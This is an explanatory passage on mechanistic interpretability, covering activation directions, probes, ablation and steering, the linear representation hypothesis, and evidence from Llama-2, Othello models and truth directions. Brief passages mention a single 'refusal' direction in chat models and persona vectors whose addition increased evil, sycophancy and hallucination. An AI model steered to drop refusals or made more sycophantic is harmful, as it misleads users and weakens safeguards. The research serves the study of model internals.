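# Linear representations of concepts in neural networks and sparse dictionary learning

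## Activations, directions and features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the training data, but they do not write the resulting computation, so they do not necessarily know how the trained network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by examining what the network computes between input and output.

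Much of this work rests on two claims. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept, such as "the text is French", as a direction in its activation space. The claim behind sparse dictionary learning is that an algorithm can find such directions from unlabelled activations, and that each direction it finds has one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the history of these ideas back to work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a network can spread a concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers trained many small classifiers on activations to see what information they contained. Sparse autoencoders, now the usual tool for dictionary learning, descend from 1990s research on sparse coding. By mid-2024 researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters.

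### How a transformer produces activation vectors

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, learned during training. This vector, called the embedding, contains general information about the token but none about the surrounding words. Many models also add information about the token's position in the text.

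The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give an example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*: the word "bank" suggests a financial institution on its own, but a river bank when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. Attention adds that context to the vector for "bank". An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token the head can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's content the head copies into the current token's vector.

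The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It projects the vector into a wider layer, applies a nonlinear function that suppresses low values, and projects the result back to the original number of dimensions. When researchers refer to a language model's neurons, they usually mean the units of this wider layer.

Neither kind of layer replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that one block performs two steps:

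x′ = x + attention(x and the earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

A normalisation step, left out here, rescales the vector before each layer processes it. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token. In a transformer, it is often the value of the residual stream at that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this term for the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

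Space in the residual stream is limited. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Information stays in the stream until a layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading information and adding its negative to the stream, which cancels it.

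The residual stream also has no privileged basis. Rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so there is no particular reason to expect its 400th coordinate to mean anything by itself. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes single neurons at least a natural place to look for meaning.

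### Images as sequences of patches

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch is a list of 768 numbers, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get the patch's embedding. The embedding has 768 dimensions in the 12-layer ViT-Base and 1,280 in the 32-layer ViT-Huge. The model then adds a learned position vector to each embedding. At the start of training, these vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn which patches are neighbours.

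The CLS token (short for "classification") is an additional token that doesn't correspond to any patch. It is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches through attention. Its final state summarizes the whole image, and a classifier uses it to predict the label.

The blocks add their outputs as they do in a language model, so a ViT also has a residual stream, with one activation vector per layer for each patch and one for the CLS token. Attention is less restricted than in a typical language model, where a token can draw only on the tokens before it, because a patch can draw on the entire image. The activation vector for a patch of sky may therefore contain information about the bird next to it, and a researcher cannot assume that what the vector represents is visible in its patch.

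### Neurons, directions, concepts, features and latents

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects called features and finds that all they have in common is being internal units on which a researcher can intervene. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The terms below distinguish the two.

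| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One unit of a layer, and so one coordinate of that layer's activation vector | Unit 300 of an MLP |
| Direction | A unit vector in activation space: a fixed mixture of coordinates | 0.6 of one coordinate and 0.8 of another |
| Concept | A property that a human can name | "The text is French" |
| Feature | A property that the model itself represents and uses, with or without a human name | Whatever the model tracks in order to continue French text |
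| Latent | One unit of a trained sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units | A unit that is active mostly on French text |

A latent is only a candidate for a feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often prefer the word "latent" because "feature" already has too many senses. Barez and colleagues count structure in activation space as a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing it changes the behaviour associated with the concept. They use "concept" broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including those humans have no description for. They caution that a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

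Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes a network much harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether these have something subtle in common, they generated images that strongly excite the neuron. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible connections.

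A monosemantic unit responds to one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron was equivalent to the latent, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Monosemanticity is a matter of degree, since 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script where the latent was strongly active, but only 25% where it was barely active. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this latent partly because it was easy to test.

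### Projection, ablation and steering

A three-dimensional example shows how researchers use a direction. The activation vector is h = (2, 1, 0), and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

Projection measures how far h extends along v. Multiplying the coordinates in pairs and adding them up gives

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0.

If v is the direction for French text, then 2.0 is the strength of "French" in this activation. The vector (1, −0.5, 3) is longer than h, but its projection on v is only 0.2.

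Ablation removes the direction. It subtracts from h the part that lies along v:

h − (h · v)v = (2, 1, 0) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0).

The result has zero projection onto v, and its components orthogonal to v are unchanged. The researcher replaces h with this vector, runs the rest of the model, and observes how the output changes.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, giving h + αv. With α = 3, the vector becomes (3.8, 3.4, 0) and its projection rises from 2.0 to 5.0. Setting α = −2 would give the same vector as ablation here, but only because the projection of h is 2.0. Steering adds the same multiple of v to every activation, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along v.

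The choice of α matters because a large enough push along almost any direction will disturb a model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore compares the steering effects of directions at values of α that shift the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. This controls the disturbance only on neutral text, and the same push may disturb the model more on a particular task.

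### Finding a direction from labelled examples

Suppose a researcher has recorded an activation vector for each text in a set, some in French and some not. There are two common ways to get a direction from these vectors.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to find weights w and a constant b such that the score w · h + b separates French from non-French activations as well as possible. The direction is w scaled to length 1. The difference of means needs no training. The researcher subtracts the mean activation of the non-French texts, μ₀, from that of the French texts, μ₁, and scales the result, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to length 1. According to *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, probes have been the dominant way to find features in language models, while the difference of means has been surprisingly effective at controlling them.

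The two directions can differ a good deal, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first neuron and doesn't affect the second, while something unrelated, such as sentence length, changes both by the same amount s. Then h = (c + s, s), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Over many examples s averages out, so the difference of means is (1, 0). The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels s and leaves exactly c. But steering along (1, −1) would also push down the second neuron, which the concept doesn't affect.

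*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction w a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. It calls the difference of means δ a pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. In the standard case, where both classes vary in the same way around their means, the best probe is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within a class. The two directions coincide if all coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, which is unlikely in a trained network. The paper also defines a continuous family of directions between the filter and the pattern. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images, its results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the difference of means.

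*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for steering with the difference of means, δ. Any linear readout w that predicts the concept better than a constant guess must give a higher average score to examples with the concept, so w · δ is positive and adding δ raises the score. Moving in any other direction fails to raise the score of at least one such readout. This makes δ the safe choice when we don't know which readout the later layers use. The argument assumes that they use a linear readout of the concept.

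A probe detects correlations, so reading a concept from activations doesn't show that changing them would change the model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they recommend treating its result as a hypothesis to test by intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily but intervening on it has almost no effect. Probes trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, tend to favour such directions.

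The opposite mistake is to take a change in behaviour as proof that the concept has gone. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating a probe's direction affected behaviour more than ablating any of 200 random directions along which the activations varied by a similar amount, but it did not erase the concept from the activations. One has to train a new probe on the altered activations to find out whether they still contain the information.

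### The chain of claims

Sharkey and colleagues present sparse dictionary learning as based on two earlier ideas, linear representation and superposition. The full argument has more steps, and most of them depend on the previous ones.

1. Concepts are directions. The model represents a concept by moving the activation vector along a fixed direction, and the contributions of different concepts add up.
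2. There are more of these directions than dimensions. The model fits them in by superposition, which means using directions that are not quite at right angles.
3. Few of them are active at once. Any one token involves only a small part of what the model can represent.
4. A sparse dictionary therefore recovers them. If an algorithm searches for a large set of directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few at a time, it will arrive at the directions that the model uses. This is a strong inference, since the standard method looks only at the activations and not at what later layers do with them.
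5. Each recovered unit has one meaning, which a person can identify and test.
6. The same holds outside language, in vision transformers, and also for behaviour that someone has hidden in a model on purpose, such as a backdoor.

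## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

The idea that concepts are directions became widely known through word vectors, which are embeddings of whole words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the vectors in the input layer of a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They found that a relationship between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset between their vectors. The best-known case is

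king − man + woman ≈ queen.

This rearranges to queen − king ≈ woman − man, so the difference between the female word and the male word is about the same in both pairs.

Later tests showed that only some relationships have a consistent offset. In an analogy test, the researcher computes a vector such as king − man + woman and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on such tests but fell below 30% on BATS, a larger collection of analogies. The analogies also use one fixed vector per word, so they don't show how a network represents a concept in a whole sentence or whether it uses the offset to compute anything.

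The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread much later. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch of the University of Chicago calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". He says he soon stopped asking whether it was true and began asking what it meant.

### Parallel differences, probes and steering vectors

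Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in use, which they call subspace, measurement and intervention. They define each at the last step of a language model, where the final matrix turns an activation vector into next-token probabilities. Let λ(x) be the final activation vector for the context x, and let γ(y) be the vector that the final matrix holds for the token y. Then

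P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

so a token is likely if its vector has a large dot product with the context's vector.

They define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same, and they consider concepts with two values, such as male⇒female. A counterfactual pair consists of two outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because turning an English word into French rules out turning it into Russian.

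In the subspace sense, a concept is linear if all its counterfactual pairs differ in the same direction u:

γ("queen") − γ("king") = αu, with α > 0.

The difference between "woman" and "man" must also be a positive multiple of u, though α may differ. This restates the word-vector analogy for the output vectors of a modern model.

In the measurement sense, a concept is linear if a linear probe can read it from the context. Park and colleagues prove that u is such a probe. When we compare the probabilities of two tokens, the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

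log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x) · u.

A probe trained on labelled texts can differ from u. If most of the French texts in its training set were about men, the probe could use gender to predict language. The direction u doesn't have this problem because it comes from pairs that differ in only one concept.

In the intervention sense, a concept is linear if adding some vector s to λ(x) changes this concept and no other. After the context "He is the monarch of England", adding s should make female words more likely without making French words more likely. Adding cs to the context changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by cα s · u. If u′ is the direction of a causally separable concept, such as language, its log-odds change in proportion to s · u′. A good steering vector must therefore satisfy

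s · u > 0 and s · u′ = 0 for every causally separable concept.

Nothing so far implies that u itself meets these conditions.

### Why the ordinary dot product is arbitrary

Training does not determine the angle between two concepts' directions, so that angle is not a reliable way to compare the concepts. Suppose a model has only two dimensions, with u = (1, 0) for gender and u′ = (0, 1) for language. The directions are at right angles, and u also works as a steering vector for gender, since u · u = 1 and u · u′ = 0.

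We can now replace every output vector (a, b) with (a + b, b), and every context vector (a, b) with (a, b − a). Each dot product between a context and a token stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But u is still (1, 0) while u′ becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them shrinks from 90° to 45°. Adding u to a context now also makes French more likely, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. To change only gender, we now have to add s = (1, −1).

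The predictions also stay the same if we replace γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so its value is the same for every choice of A. Generalizing from this kind of argument, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector change in different ways when the coordinates change, even though software stores both as lists of d numbers. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, which the researcher has to choose. This is also why a probe's direction differs from the difference of means.

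Park and colleagues choose a rule under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They call it the causal inner product and write it with a matrix M:

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀMu′ = 0.

This choice connects the three senses because it makes Mu a steering vector. Setting s = Mu gives s · u′ = uᵀMu′ = 0 and s · u = uᵀMu > 0, which are the two conditions above. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and Mu = (1, −1), as required. A researcher can therefore get u from pairs of words, use it as a probe, and multiply it by M to get a steering vector.

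To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is nearly independent of its value on a causally separable one. For instance, knowing that a word is French hardly helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves as many free parameters as the model has dimensions. They set these to the simplest values, without a principled reason, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the output vectors.

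They tested the theory on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the average difference for the concept's other pairs much more than differences between random words did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Adding the male⇒female steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

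Most causally separable concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues were surprised to find a similar result with the ordinary dot product in LLaMA-2, but the dot product failed to capture meaning in Gemma-2B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the importance of this orthogonality, arguing that it appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so a small inner product is weak evidence about what the model has learned. The same objection applies to the finding that steering one concept leaves others unchanged, since at the last layer this measures the same dot products. The agreement between word pairs is stronger evidence, because random vectors don't point in the same direction.

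### Features that add and scale

Park and colleagues define linearity through contrasts at the model's output. Another definition, common in work on sparse autoencoders, concerns how a whole activation vector is put together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a layer as representing a set of features by a weighted sum of vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here each vᵢ belongs to one feature, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present.

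In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that his team's earlier definition mixed up two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single direction. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah uses "linear" only for the second claim. For example, the activation for an angry sentence in French would be a French vector plus an anger vector, and more anger would mean a larger multiple of the anger vector.

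A feature can have several dimensions under this definition. The note responds to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along the ray makes the feature stronger, and moving around the circle changes the day. Each ray has a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", so a probe for Tuesday will still find a direction. Successful probing and steering therefore support linearity in Olah's sense but don't show that features are one-dimensional. Olah suggests continuity as a sign of a multidimensional feature. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it probably doesn't represent the days as seven separate features.

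Olah considers addition the more important property. A matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of its effects on each term, W(v₁ + v₂) = Wv₁ + Wv₂, so researchers can study how the weights act on one feature at a time. This approach works equally well if a feature occupies a plane. If features did not add, researchers would have to rethink how to interpret weights.

Features can add linearly without being readable by a linear probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the first property linear representation and the second linear accessibility. For example, three vectors of equal length in a plane, at 120° to each other, sum to zero. Any linear readout must therefore give them scores that also sum to zero, so it cannot give 1 to one vector and 0 to the other two. If only one feature is active at a time, a nonlinear rule can still tell them apart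 easily. Olah considers adding a requirement that features be almost linearly readable, but is unsure how to formalise it.

### Why training might favour linear representations

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that linearity follows from next-token prediction and from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. They start with a simplified model of language in which every token expresses a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, and no two lists share a token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

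Jiang and colleagues first consider contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the trained model gives the same odds of female to male in all such contexts, whatever the other concepts are. The log-odds are λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) for royalty and λ(x) · (γ("woman") − γ("man")) for ordinary people. If these are equal for every such λ(x), the two differences have the same projection onto the space spanned by these context vectors, so they are parallel within that space. This is the subspace sense of linearity. The condition on the odds holds if the concepts are independent in the training data. Real text often violates it, since a context about a men's football team changes the odds of a male word without determining the gender. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for language modelling.

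Their second argument doesn't need this condition and concerns contexts that do determine gender. If the context requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be zero. The exponential formula reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely large dot products, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the vector difference between "queen" and "king". As this difference grows, its direction approaches the one that separates the female context from the male context by the widest margin. If those contexts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), this direction is (1, −1). It depends only on the two contexts, so the difference between "woman" and "man" approaches the same direction.

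The proof covers a small part of the real training problem. It uses two contexts, trains only the output vectors while the context vectors stay fixed, and assumes an exponential loss. A real model learns both sets of vectors at once. Jiang and colleagues still found linear representations in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the strict condition in their first argument. They also argue that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which would explain why that dot product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2.

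Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, take a different route and drop the requirement that each combination of concepts has its own token. Their concepts can have more than two values and can depend on each other in any way. They ask what the activation vector must contain if the model predicts perfectly, and find that

λ(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket lists the log-probability of each possible combination c of concept values, given the context x. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts, so the activation is approximately a linear function of these log-probabilities.

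The derivation sets the model's formula for P(y | x) equal to the true probability and takes logarithms. For any combination c, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

Averaging over the combinations that the token y could express and subtracting the same equation for a reference token removes the normalising constant. With enough different tokens, this gives one equation for each dimension of λ(x), and solving these equations produces the result. The result is approximate because of the last term on the right.

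The result needs several assumptions:

- The model has enough data and capacity, and training succeeds, so its predictions match the true probabilities.
- There are enough tokens whose output vectors differ in linearly independent ways. Liu and colleagues consider this mild, because random initial weights almost always satisfy it.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
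- The tokens used in the equations differ little in what each reveals about the concepts on its own, and swapping one for another in a given context barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

The formula connects to Olah's definition when the concepts are independent given the context. The log-probability of a combination is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so each concept adds its own term to the activation. But twenty yes-or-no concepts already have more than a million combinations, while LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions. So A generally cannot be inverted, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover every concept. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) uses a related result, that classifiers recover the underlying features up to a linear transformation, and proposes sparse coding to separate the features that the transformation has mixed.

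A larger gap is that these theories of language models apply only to the last layer, just before the final matrix. Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. One suggestion is that linear storage makes information easy for later layers to retrieve, but Lee and colleagues call this largely speculative. They also describe a study of GPT-J and OLMo by Merullo and others, which found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. It is unclear whether frequency causes the linearity.

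### Concepts without a word pair

The definition Park and colleagues use depends on pairs of single tokens, and many words are not single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the final matrix has no vector for the whole word. Other tokens are shared by several words. The token for the French word "bas" is also the beginning of "basalt" and "basil", which adds noise to its vector.

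Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, raise two problems with defining concepts by word pairs. First, the pair "king" and "queen" can stand for male and female, words beginning with k and q, or neighbouring playing cards. Second, a concept such as truthfulness has no word pair, because no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. The definition is also restricted because many concepts have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend it to some of these, such as whether the output is about an animal.

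Nguyen and Leng replace word pairs with pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. They record the difference d between the two activation vectors, scale each difference to length 1, and add the results:

s ∝ d₁/‖d₁‖ + d₂/‖d₂‖ + …

Scaling the differences to the same length gives every pair equal influence. If the differences are (10, 0) and (0, 1), a difference of means points almost entirely along the first coordinate, while this method weights both coordinates equally. The length can be Euclidean or based on the covariance of the token vectors, as in the causal inner product. In tests on LLaMA models, Nguyen and Leng report better monitoring and steering than with earlier methods.

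The method works at any layer and for any concept that prompts can express, but it loses some of the original definition's usefulness. Nguyen and Leng define a binary concept as a unit vector and assume that the differences scatter around it, so their framework cannot test whether concepts are represented linearly. If the truthful prompts are also more formal, the resulting direction will include formality.

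Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is often too vague to test. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false if even one feature has a different shape, and researchers have already reported features shaped like circles and spirals. The weak version, that some features are directions, is one that no counterexample can refute. They propose that every claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether it concerns formation or use. Formation means that a linear readout predicts the feature with an average error below a stated limit. Establishing use also requires an intervention.

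## Evidence that language models represent concepts as directions

Some studies of language models test only formation, and others also test use.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models trained only on text represent where places are. They ran 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted locations within the United States and New York City, the years historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of headlines.

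In the largest model, the linear probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of held-out places on the world map. The figure was 89% for release dates and 75% for headlines, but only 36% for places in New York, most of which are obscure. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units reached 93% on the world map and did slightly worse than the linear one on New York. Because the extra flexibility helped so little, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the information is linear, or at least linearly decodable.

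They also considered a less interesting explanation, that the model has one yes-or-no direction per country and no representation of latitude. A probe could then give the France direction a weight of 46 and the Kenya direction a weight of 0, which would place every town at the latitude of its country's center. The map would look good, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

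Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the locations of places, with a whole country left out, and then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 50%. Leaving out the country raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction on the map but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into degrees. They could not rule out that the model instead uses a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that do not follow national borders.

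### The board in Othello

Board games allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows the exact state of the board at every step. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares such as A4. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one, so memorised games can't explain the result.

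Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% in an untrained network. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. To test whether the model uses this information, they adjusted its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed moves and illegal ones as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the model uses an essentially nonlinear representation of the board.

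Later work has supported the first half of that conclusion better than the second. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 75% to 99.6%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc is then

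c = m × t,

with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the model stores m along a direction v, a black disc moves the activation along +v on black's turns and along −v on white's. The two cancel over a game, so v says nothing about colour on average. Storing t along another direction would not help a linear probe, because a product of two features is not a weighted sum of them. The 75% is roughly what a probe would score if it could tell empty squares from occupied ones but had to guess the colour, since about half of the squares are empty over a typical game.

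The linear directions also worked for interventions. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square at each layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier, more complicated edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout with very similar features.

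The model trained on Othello moves is the clearest case of a model that both forms and uses a linear code, although it is tiny and its vocabulary has only 60 moves. It represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by color, which is the obvious concept to a human. A failed linear probe may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. This also makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can answer any failure by proposing that better labels exist.

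The board directions do not explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, although Nanda and colleagues had expected the model to work out the board first. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares remain empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it may combine several methods.

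### Correlates, control tasks and the case of truth

The main objection to probing is that a probe may detect a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a probe for latitude may detect which country a place is in. A probe with many weights can also memorise its training examples.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is memorising. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a probe to predict these labels from the activations. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. When accuracy is high but selectivity is low, the result reflects the probe's ability to memorise more than the model's representations. Control tasks don't rule out that a probe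 is detecting a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself, because a correlate is also a real pattern in the activations and a probe that relies on one can have high selectivity.

Testing a probe on a different kind of data is a better way to check whether it detects the concept or only a correlate. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this for truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models simple true and false statements on several topics, including the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others, especially in the larger models. Something that correlates with truth in statements about cities, such as the city's fame, is unlikely to do so in statements about numbers. The data also included negated sentences, whose true versions are often the less probable text, so a probe that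 detected only plausible wording would fail on them.

Marks and Tegmark then added the truth direction to the model's activations for a false statement, which made the model more likely to label the statement true. Subtracting the direction from the activations for a true statement had the opposite effect. The difference-of-means direction changed the output more than the direction from a trained probe of similar accuracy.

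### Character traits and emotions

Researchers have since applied the difference of means to broader properties of a model's behaviour. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied a range of chat models and linked each model's refusal of harmful requests to a single direction.

A year later, Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues extended the approach to character traits in *Persona Vectors*. From only a description of a trait, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it and questions likely to bring it out. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for answers given under the two kinds of instructions. In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination increased these traits. Further training on flawed data moved the activations along the same vectors, and the size of this shift correlated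 with how much the trait changed. This is a stronger result than steering alone, because the shift came from training rather than from researchers adding the vector.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The emotion's vector is the mean activation over its stories minus the mean over all emotions. Because these raw vectors sometimes responded to unrelated properties, they removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

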